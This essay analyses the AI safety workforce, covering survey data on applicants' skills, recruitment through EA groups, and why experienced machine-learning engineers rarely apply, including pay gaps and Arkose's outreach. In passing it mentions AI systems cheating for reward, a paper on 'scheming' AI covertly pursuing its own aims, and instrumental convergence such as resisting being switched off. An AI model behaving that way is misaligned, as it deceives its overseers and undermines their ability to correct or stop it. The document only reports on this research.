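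Mathematicians were common in effective altruism (EA), but philosophers were in fifth place, well behind computer scientists. People may believe that philosophers dominate partly because the movement began among Oxford philosophers, who are still some of its best-known members. Philosophy is also a small subject at most universities, so philosophers could still be much more common in EA than among graduates generally, and a visitor would notice them.

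Neither survey sampled applicants. Dullaghan warns that nobody knows the true makeup of the EA movement, and that the questionnaire mainly reached people who follow its media. Many respondents planned to earn money and donate it, or to work on global poverty, and some AI safety applicants have no connection to EA. The figures also date from when the field was far smaller, and people who have heard of AI safety since then may have studied other subjects. Still, the figures make it unlikely that philosophers ever made up most of the applicant pool, unless the movement's philosophers were far more interested in AI safety work than its programmers were.

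Most people in the movement weren't students, either. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 69% of respondents were not students and fewer than 15% were undergraduates. But the median age was 27, so many had left university and had worked for only a few years. For employers, this inexperience is a different problem from having studied the wrong subject.

### Skills in the EA movement and skills its leaders wanted

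A computer science degree does not guarantee that somebody can run machine-learning experiments, so Rethink Charity's supplementary report on the 2019 survey is more useful than the list of subjects. It covers the areas in which respondents had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 people who answered, 27.2% had that much experience in software engineering, 17.7% in management and 16.7% in mathematics and statistics. Only 8.5%, or 103 people, had it in machine learning, and 13 people in technical AI safety.

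So there were about three experienced software engineers for every person experienced in machine learning. If the applicant pool in those years resembled the movement, the typical technical applicant was a programmer who had never specialised in machine learning. Actual applicants may have been somewhat better qualified. Among respondents who belonged to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, 14% had experience in machine learning and 4% in technical AI safety.

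Rethink Charity compared these skills with the results of a separate survey. In that survey, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which supports the movement's groups and conferences) and 80,000 Hours asked EA leaders what talent they would need over the next five years. For the movement as a whole, the leaders most often named government and policy expertise (12.9% of responses) and management (12.3%). For their own organisations, they most often named generalist researchers, operations staff and managers. Machine learning and technical AI expertise made up about 7% of responses to each question.

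The percentages can't be compared directly, because one set measures how often leaders mentioned a skill and the other measures how many members had it. If a skill made up 7% of the leaders' mentions, the number of hires needed could be five or five hundred. Rethink Charity therefore compared only the rankings and concluded that members had too little experience in policy, generalist research and technical AI work, and perhaps too much in machine learning.

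The last two parts of that conclusion seem to contradict each other because leaders and members were given different categories. Leaders had one option for machine learning and technical AI expertise together, while members had separate options for machine learning and technical AI safety. The machine learning group had 103 people and the technical AI safety group had 13, so the expertise looks plentiful or scarce among members depending on which group is compared with the leaders' answer. Similarly, Farida counts as a machine-learning expert, but she would not meet the needs of an employer that wants someone already familiar with AI safety.

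Rethink Charity also compared people who had worked at EA organisations with people who wanted to. Those who had worked there more often had experience in management, operations and generalist research, while aspiring staff more often had experience in policy and machine learning. If the mix of existing staff reflects what employers need, more aspiring staff had machine-learning experience than EA organisations needed. But these organisations included charity evaluators, community groups and animal welfare organisations, most of which did not train models, so an AI company's safety team could still have had a severe shortage of people with that experience.

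Like the heads of organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey, these leaders favoured management and policy over machine learning. The supply side is harder to follow over time because Rethink Priorities cut the questions on skills and level of education from the 2020 survey to make room for others.

### Applicants to employers

Employers and fellowships probably attract different applicants. *Applying to MATS* describes a background in machine learning as helpful but not required for technical researchers. OpenAI invites people from social science, privacy and human-computer interaction, as well as computer science, to apply for its safety fellowship. People without machine-learning experience have good reason to apply to such programmes, but less reason to apply for Anthropic's alignment post, which requires significant engineering experience. Some applicants might go straight for a job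 instead of spending three months as a fellow, so the programmes' figures would never include them.

Both tendencies would make an employer's applicants more experienced than those of MATS or ARENA. But sending a CV takes far less effort than a coding test or a research proposal, so employers may also receive many applications from people who know they are unlikely to qualify. Which effect is stronger could vary from job to job.

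Employers gave MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours their opinions of applicants, but none of the resulting studies breaks applicants down by degree subject or years of machine-learning experience. The claim of a mismatch depends on both. Degree subject alone would be misleading, because a physicist may have spent five years training models and a computer science graduate may have spent them building websites. Years of experience alone would not show whether the field attracts many people from the wrong disciplines or many beginners from the right ones.

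MATS probably holds the most useful unpublished data. Reviewers for the empirical track of its cohort 10 had separate scores for each applicant's machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The form also asked how long people had been involved with AI safety, and MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* uses an answer in years for 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants. Combined with degree subjects, those records could distinguish applicants like Marta from those like Owen, at least among people who apply for fellowships.

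## How does the field recruit, and whom does that reach?

For most of the field's history, people learned about AI safety through a few websites, student groups and friends, many of them connected with effective altruism. These channels are partly responsible for the mismatch between applicants and employers' needs, as critics suspect, because student groups include few people who train models for a living. But they explain why applicants are young better than they explain what applicants studied.

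### From philosophy to student groups

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worried that a very capable AI could end humanity. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many prominent researchers say his writing, which includes a long Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join the field. His readers gathered on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a community that tries to reason more accurately and overlaps heavily with EA.

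The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later gave the field a research agenda for machine learning. It set out five technical problems, including how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Before the paper, someone could follow nearly every argument about AI risk without ever having worked with a neural network. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that, because of these beginnings, the field still admires lone researchers more than people who build organisations. This may be one reason managers are scarce.

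By the early 2020s, EA and AI safety organisers had built a fairly regular path from first contact to job application. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrates this path with the careers of people who now work in the field. Its author chose these examples and works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds much of this recruitment.

People often enter AI safety after reading a book about it. In Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He took a master's in machine learning and started a doctorate to prepare for safety work, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a similar book when he arrived at Harvard.

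Student groups let new readers meet others interested in the same ideas. At Harvard, Wu joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to human survival. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, joined a reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends. He thinks he needed to be around clever people who were planning such careers before he could seriously consider one himself.

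Career advice can then show people how to try the work. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as weird and vague. In a call during his second year at university, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try AI safety work without committing his life to it, and introduced him to people in the field. After a year of internships he joined Anthropic, and he is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

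Newcomers can meet employers at conferences and retreats. Max Nadeau flew to California for a small workshop in 2022, expecting to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching post at Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks, and the post led to an internship. Between events, people keep up with the field on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where researchers often publish results and argue about them.

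Finally, someone encourages the newcomer to apply. Wu says older students at Harvard made sure he applied for things and didn't get lost. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker, applied for her first fellowship after a member of Oxford's EA group suggested it.

Several of these people became interested in AI safety before they learned machine learning. Student groups and retreats look for people who might become researchers, so newcomers don't need experience with models at that stage. An engineer with ten years in industry is much less likely to come across them. She has no student group, cannot easily take six weeks off, and may not know anyone who would urge her to apply.

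### What recruits say influenced them

Coefficient Giving has better evidence than a handful of stories. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff of AI companies and of technical, policy and training organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Each could name up to four influences on their career path, without a list to choose from, so "my partner" was as good an answer as a fellowship. Coefficient Giving then sorted the answers into categories, partly by judgement. The most common were:

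| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (not further defined) | 22 | 7% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
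| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |

Twelve of the fifteen people in the Lightcone row named LessWrong. Nine people named Redwood, seven of them for its machine-learning bootcamps, and six named MATS. The four philosophers in the table, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom and Ord, received 55 mentions between them. The difference is partly because the answers mostly describe what happened from 2020 to 2022, when the technical programmes were new and small.

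Coefficient Giving also found that 60% of respondents named at least one organisation or programme that it was funding. This figure needs more caution than the rest, because one purpose of the survey was to evaluate those grants. The foundation found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. If a funder asks a student group for the names of promising people, the group will suggest its own members, who will truthfully answer that the group influenced them. An engineer who moved into safety from another team at Google after reading a paper may not be suggested by any group. Respondents also knew that the foundation was running the survey, which may have brought its grantees to mind.

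*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges these problems, and its author's team tries to correct for some of them when using the data. The size of the distortion is unknown, but the 2024 EA Survey shows how large one such bias can be. In that survey, 15.8% of respondents had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours. Excluding people who had reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours cut that share by more than a quarter, to 11.5%.

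Neither survey can show how many people a channel puts off. A group that turns two of its five members into researchers gets the same credit as one that does so for two of a hundred and annoys the rest. Rose makes this point in *Introduction & Takeaways* about the foundation's similar 2020 survey, which recorded mainly success stories. Respondents to that survey first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of 20. When they divided credit among their largest influences, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to particular people they had talked to, 15% to writing and 10% to groups and forums.

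The 2024 EA Survey, which covers the whole movement, found that personal contacts were the most common way of first hearing about EA (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours and then by books, articles and blog posts (12.7%). When asked to select everything that had helped them get involved, 59.2% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours, 45% personal contacts and 30.6% an EA group. Personal contacts had helped 60.9% of highly engaged respondents get involved, but only 26.5% of less engaged ones. Friends may make people more committed, or committed people may make more friends in the movement.

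LessWrong introduced 39.1% of respondents to EA in the 2014 survey, but less than 10% by 2024. Deliberate outreach, such as an advert or a student group, accounted for 31.2% of first encounters in 2024. Another 24% of respondents came across something the movement had produced, such as a book, without anyone promoting it to them. The remaining 44.8% heard of EA in some other way, such as from a friend or a newspaper. Although the movement works hard at recruitment, its organisers therefore control only part of who joins.

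### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton examined career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions to study how this community keeps itself going. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they argue that several overlapping communities interested in EA, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

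They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might choose a career in AI safety on the advice of a forum, read forecasts there that powerful AI is near, and enter a research competition that members of the same community fund and judge. If the student wins, the prize helps them get a job, and they can then advise the next student. Members also spread the community's ideas by taking jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

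*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn of intellectual monoculture, since the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to document and publish enough for outsiders to challenge their claims. The study appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry, and Hendrix interviewed the issue's editors and contributors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The study describes practices and does not count recruits by profession or degree, so it cannot show that the culture favours philosophers over engineers. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary recruit who is a computer science undergraduate.

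Transformer describes a field whose members often work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sometimes live together and date each other. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. This insularity affects technical skill. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Someone could succeed at every step of the field's own path and still know too little of the literature covered in an ordinary machine-learning doctorate.

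Some insiders agree with the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* highlights overly theoretical arguments and insularity, two of the mistakes these experts thought the community was making. The interviewer looked for senior people who were easy to reach and had varied opinions and backgrounds. None came from MIRI, which many of the experts criticised, so MIRI had little chance to respond.

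### Reasons to recruit people who already care

ARENA deliberately advertises to a narrow audience because it wants applicants who already have some familiarity with AI safety. It selects them for technical aptitude and for how likely they are to go into safety rather than general AI development. The second criterion matters because its reinforcement learning course would be just as useful to someone who wanted to build a more powerful chatbot.

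Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* debated whether such training speeds up AI development. One used invented numbers to show why the danger might be small. In the example, 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The first group grows by 5% and the second by 50%, so the ratio between them falls from 10:1 to 7:1. Another commenter, apparently from MATS, wrote that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs eight to one.

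The calculation assumes that the balance between the groups is what matters. Someone who thinks safety researchers mainly need more time would count all 500 additional capabilities researchers as a loss. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely, out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and thought that, counting the companies, these efforts had probably done more harm than good. The post's author replied that one would then also have to credit the efforts with the whole movement against catastrophic risks. The example complicates the case for narrow recruitment, since concern about AI risk did not stop people from founding companies that build powerful AI.

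According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally disagree that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities.

The worry about acceleration also applies much more to bootcamps than to jobs. ARENA adds to the number of people who can train models when it teaches a physicist to do it. A safety team that hires Farida, who has trained models for nine years, teaches her little that would help an AI company build a stronger system, and it takes her away from whatever she was building before. So a bootcamp can have good reason to advertise narrowly even if employers should advertise widely.

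Employers have other reasons to prefer people who share their aims. Researchers on a loosely supervised team make many choices that nobody checks, such as whether to report an inconvenient result or which experiment to drop. An employer may trust people who care about the outcome to make these choices well. A bad hire can also hurt the organisation after leaving it. If several former staff found a company that accelerates AI, donors may wonder whether they should have funded the organisation that employed them.

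Known people are also easier to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a small team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to consider someone he already knows, whereas he has to investigate a stranger from the internet. This is a serious consideration for a team of four with no recruiter, but a weaker excuse for a large AI company, which has the resources for interviews and work tests. Small organisations could also share the work of vetting. Suggestions in the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety* include joint hiring rounds and a common list of candidates who have already passed an assessment.

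### Did recruitment cause the mismatch?

There are several reasons to doubt that recruiters would have attracted a different applicant pool by spending the 2010s at machine-learning conferences instead of freshers' fairs. A different pool is what we would expect if the choice of channels produced today's.

Students are easier to recruit than people with established careers. A second-year undergraduate can change plans after one good conversation, while a 40-year-old engineer may have to give up a salary, a pension and a senior position. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that some students start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. The same effort spent recruiting in industry might have persuaded far fewer people. If so, the applicant pool would be young mainly because young people were more willing to join.

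Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer. This view was partly connected to how the field recruited. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion, and Krueger has written that dubious claims on LessWrong led some established researchers to dismiss the people there. More outreach in the same style could have deepened that suspicion.

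Money was also short. Government science agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so organisations depended on a few donors, mostly with ties to EA, and could hardly outbid technology companies for engineers. Students needed much less money. Hobbhahn says a personal grant removed his worries about whether safety research was financially responsible. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the field's current situation, at least for recruitment and training, since Coefficient Giving's team for this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

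There is still some evidence that student groups made a difference. In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40% to 55% of the credit respondents gave to EA groups. Groups at other leading universities received very little, and Rose names Princeton and MIT as places where there may have been room for much more. MIT students are presumably no less suited to AI safety than Harvard students, so an active group probably brought in people the field would otherwise have missed. The comparison is rough, because some of the groups were newer and the foundation mostly invited people it or its advisers knew.

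Recruits give mixed answers about what would have happened without this support. Kaufman thinks he would have been more confused about what to do without the Harvard group. Brewer guesses that being around people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped her up by about six months. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have found his way into the field anyway, but that a grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much sooner.

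This evidence suggests that the field's recruitment routes affect how senior its applicants are more than what they studied. University groups mostly recruit students, so a field that relies on them will get many applicants like Owen, who are keen, well informed and inexperienced. But these groups can recruit computer scientists as easily as philosophers, and computer science was the most common subject in the EA movement. Marta, who followed the alignment literature for years from a mathematics department, is more typical of the older route through online writing. Both routes tend to miss people like Farida.

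### Recent outreach to the public

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through EA than directly, and suggests that the direct route has since become more common. Much of the popular material is now about AI alone, including the scenario *AI 2027*, the video channel AI in Context and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

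*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes a transition that began when a recommendation algorithm showed its author a video about *AI 2027*. The author read more, entered what the post calls "the EA funnel" and took an introductory EA course, and later volunteered and had two career-advice calls. The advisers confirmed that the field needed the author's skills, although job boards seldom reflected that need. The video had reached someone new, who then followed much the same path as earlier recruits.

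Most of the new outreach has a political purpose. Soares has toured with his book and spoken at a protest, and the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, helps people make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Transformer describes these efforts as attempts to win over voters and customers. They may attract good communicators and policy staff, but there is no particular reason to expect many of the viewers to be experienced machine-learning engineers.

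Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to outreach, because the public became far more interested in AI over the same period. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth since 2017 to that interest and much of it to active recruitment and training, which 80,000 Hours does itself.

University groups also remain a route into the field. 34th Street's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (April 2026) reports on the first general meeting of a revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, whose president is an engineering student from the class of 2029. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes university groups and workshops for young people as extremely neglected relative to what they have achieved. But its list of projects worth starting also includes programmes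 in the Bay Area for mid-career professionals, who have had few equivalents of the student group.

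## Why do experienced machine-learning practitioners rarely apply?

The field's usual ways of recruiting tend to miss people like Farida, the speech-recognition engineer. Many of them know little about AI safety. Many others agree that AI could go badly wrong and that somebody should work on the problem, but don't think it should be them. Pay, location and access to models are further obstacles, mostly for jobs outside the AI companies.

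### How rare are they?

The claim could mean that few practitioners apply, or that few applicants are practitioners. The first is almost certainly true, but it is little evidence for the second, because there are so many practitioners. For a survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024. If one in a hundred of them applied for a safety job, there would be about 1,650 applicants, more than the number of people 80,000 Hours counted as working full time in the field in 2025. The list includes social scientists and people who only use AI as a tool, but even if only half the people on it were counted, the same rate would produce more than 800 applicants.

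The claim that few applicants are practitioners is harder to check. MATS's published figures give applicants' level of education but not their years of machine-learning work. They also omit everyone who enters the field without applying. For example, an OpenAI engineer who moves to the company's safety team may only need to persuade two managers, and she won't appear in any fellowship or job board's figures. Others leave AI companies for non-profits. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Application counts therefore understate how many experienced people take up safety work, but only the companies' staff records would show by how much.

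Academics can also move into AI safety without applying for a job. A professor who wins a grant for safety research can change her topic without leaving her post. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, including universities and individual researchers, according to Transformer.

Something besides salary, location and access to a company's models seems to keep experienced practitioners from applying. An engineer could lose all three by moving to a non-profit, but she keeps them if she joins a safety team at her own company. If losing them were the main obstacle, companies would easily fill their safety teams with experienced people, and only outside organisations would have shortages. But Ryan Kidd of MATS says technical posts are extremely hard to fill even when the employer has the money.

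### Do they know about the field?

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly thought that it wasn't their problem, that they had the wrong skills, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems. Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so the true share of interested researchers was probably lower.

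Three years later, many experts still didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience about their familiarity with several concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as not being switched off. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem.

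People who knew less about AI safety research were also less worried about AI. Among those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

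The data support that conclusion only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, who know the terms and take the risks seriously, which may explain part of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

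Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four passages: a warning about advanced technology by Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner or Bill Joy, or a news article that didn't mention human-level AI. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. But a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so it could have missed a small effect. Gates's interviews seem to have influenced people more. Five to six months later, 51% of the interviewees said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. However, there was no comparison group, and some interviewees may have answered this way out of politeness.

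Unfamiliarity with AI safety probably stops some practitioners from applying, if only because they don't know the jobs exist. But a practitioner who learns what instrumental convergence means may still not want to work on it.

### Agreeing with the worry without taking the job

Most ML researchers say in surveys that they support safety research in general. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Assuming that somebody eventually builds very advanced AI, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

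The survey also gave respondents a summary of the alignment problem, described as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading it, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field. However, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 57% thought it was harder.

Those last two answers matter more than the 70% to someone choosing what to do next. A researcher with a good record in computer vision can want society to spend more on alignment and still believe that her next vision paper will be as valuable as alignment work and more likely to succeed. Similarly, 77% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people overstated those risks.

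In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and 87% of them thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

Those numbers are compatible with the AI Impacts results, though they look bad for a field that grew out of fears of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fake news, which she can already see. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future by asking them for probabilities of extinction. Their own question has a different weakness, since it doesn't record a respondent's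 second-greatest worry.

The 3% is also a poor estimate of how many practitioners could find a suitable safety job. Malicious use came top of the list, and testing whether a model would help somebody build a weapon is a normal part of AI safety. A researcher who finds rogue AI implausible could still believe fully in that work, but she may never look at the adverts if she thinks the whole field is about rogue AI.

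More recent evidence suggests that concern has grown, at least among people close to the leading companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. These results can't be generalized to the whole profession, though. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations and seven through papers on topics such as self-improving AI.

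By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ too much to measure the change, but disagreement about the risk is probably a weaker explanation for why experienced practitioners rarely apply than it was three years ago.

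### Distrust of the field's habits

A practitioner who accepts the risk may still be wary of the people who study it. The field's insularity and publishing habits put off some academics. Mainstream ML researchers build careers on papers at conferences such as NeurIPS. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish there. According to Transformer, they usually give three reasons: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write ML papers, and they are too busy. An academic who joined a safety team outside academia and stopped publishing might find it hard to get another university post.

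Some critics also doubt the quality of the research. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. The paper takes the danger seriously but raises the concern that a small group of like-minded researchers is reading too much into the evidence, as ape-language researchers did fifty years ago. The style of the writing matters too. Field notes Gates's finding that ML researchers prefer material that is more technical, less philosophical and written by other ML researchers. Much of AI safety's early writing was neither technical nor by ML researchers.

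A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers closely for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A professor who wants to publish freely therefore has a reason to avoid AI companies' safety teams as well, though this would not stop her from joining an independent non-profit.

Only a handful of people made these complaints, so we can't tell from them how many practitioners stay away as a result. Ordinary ML has also become more like AI safety in this respect. Most of its researchers now post papers online before any peer review, and Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Distrust also doesn't seem to deter young people. Naomi Saphra of Harvard calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer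 science departments, which have no trouble finding students for it.

According to Transformer, those students' demand for advisers has pushed some academics in natural language processing to study the inner workings of models. These academics needed only students who wanted to work on the subject, and didn't have to join the safety community, move house or change employer.

### What a move would cost in pay

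Adverts from an AI company, a government institute and a fellowship give a rough idea of what an experienced engineer could earn in AI safety. The monthly figures use an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Position | Advertised pay | Per month, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alignment researcher, later advert | $350,000 to $500,000 a year | 29,200 to 41,700 |
| AI Security Institute researcher, most offers | £65,000 to £145,000 a year | 7,000 to 15,700 |
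| MATS fellow | $6,400 a month | 6,400 |

Anthropic requires significant experience, so its salaries are best compared with the top of the institute's range, which is £145,000, or about $188,500. That is 54% of the lowest salary in Anthropic's advert, a difference of at least $160,000 a year before counting any shares in the company. Living costs in London and San Francisco differ, and the institute is a government body, not a non-profit. But the small organisations that spoke to BlueDot also said they couldn't match the pay of large technology companies.

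This pay gap is a good reason for an engineer at an AI company not to join an institute or a small non-profit. It can't explain why she would avoid Anthropic's alignment team, because the better-paid job in the table is a safety job.

Pay is also a weak explanation for academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 77% of the researchers they surveyed worked at universities or research organisations. The average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Even the institute's salary would be a pay rise for many people in universities.

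### Routes, cities and models

Farida would get little out of the usual ways into the field. ARENA would take five unpaid weeks and mostly teach her what she already knows. A MATS fellowship would pay less than a quarter of Anthropic's lowest advertised salary, and she might have no job when it ended after twelve weeks. She would also have to hand over her team of eight. She lacks safety context and a reason to care about the problem. The interested researchers in Gates's interviews wanted something similar, asking which concrete problems they could work on with the skills they already had.

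Experienced practitioners don't have to take the beginner's route, however. 80,000 Hours tells strong engineers that they could apply for jobs right away, and Anthropic's alignment job advert doesn't require a fellowship. The design of the programmes matters mainly for people who want to test their interest before giving up a career. Unlike a student, a team leader can't do that over a summer.

Location rules out some people, because so much of the field is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Of the researchers who told O’Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 25% were in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom. Nearly two-thirds were in other countries, including 29% in the European Union. A researcher in Munich with two children at school would need a strong reason to move for a safety job. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their main offices in London and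 the Bay Area, so many of the engineers safety employers most want to hire already live nearby.

Access to the best models gives researchers a reason to stay at the companies that build them. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that work done without such access can seem less relevant. In 2026, outside users also faced interruptions and delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Outside access may become more limited, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies and governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

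Working inside an AI company does not always give researchers much more access to models. Access varies within the companies, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do. Outsiders can also run many safety experiments on open-weight models, and the AI Security Institute tests some companies' models before release. Limited access therefore gives practitioners little reason to avoid AI safety, though it may reasonably affect which employers they prefer.

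### Arkose's attempt to recruit them

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that tried to bring experienced ML professionals into technical AI safety. Its staff wrote to between 200 and 500 of them every week and offered a one-to-one call. On the call, they introduced the risks, connected safety research to the person's own expertise and suggested jobs, grants or reading. They also put some people in touch with one of 41 expert advisers.

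Arkose reports that only 2.3% of the ML professionals it emailed responded, or roughly five to twelve people a week. Surveys of similar people did better: 7.6% of those invited by O'Donovan and colleagues started the questionnaire, and 15% answered the AI Impacts survey. Arkose's low response rate shows that reaching ML professionals by email is slow, but it doesn't prove that they are hostile to AI safety, because a conversation with a stranger, which lasted 37 minutes on average, is a bigger request than a form.

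Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 professionals, 179 of whom it reached by emailing authors at three leading conferences. Arkose reports that, of the 52% who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. They answered straight after the call, before they could have done much about it. Arkose also set goals with 114 people and asked participants six months later what they had done. When a reader asked about career changes, it declined to share specific successes publicly, for privacy reasons. The published results therefore show that many experienced people found a conversation useful, but not how many took up safety work.

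Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise money. In its appeal, it had asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. That is about $250 to $670 a call, not counting the remaining funds. One MATS fellow's stipend for twelve weeks is nearly $18,000, which would have paid for about 27 calls at the higher price. The calls would therefore have been good value even if only one in twenty had brought an experienced researcher into the field. Funders may have doubted that the calls were bringing such researchers in. Several told Arkose that it was close to meeting their standard, but gave it very little feedback. Arkose guessed that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior people off.

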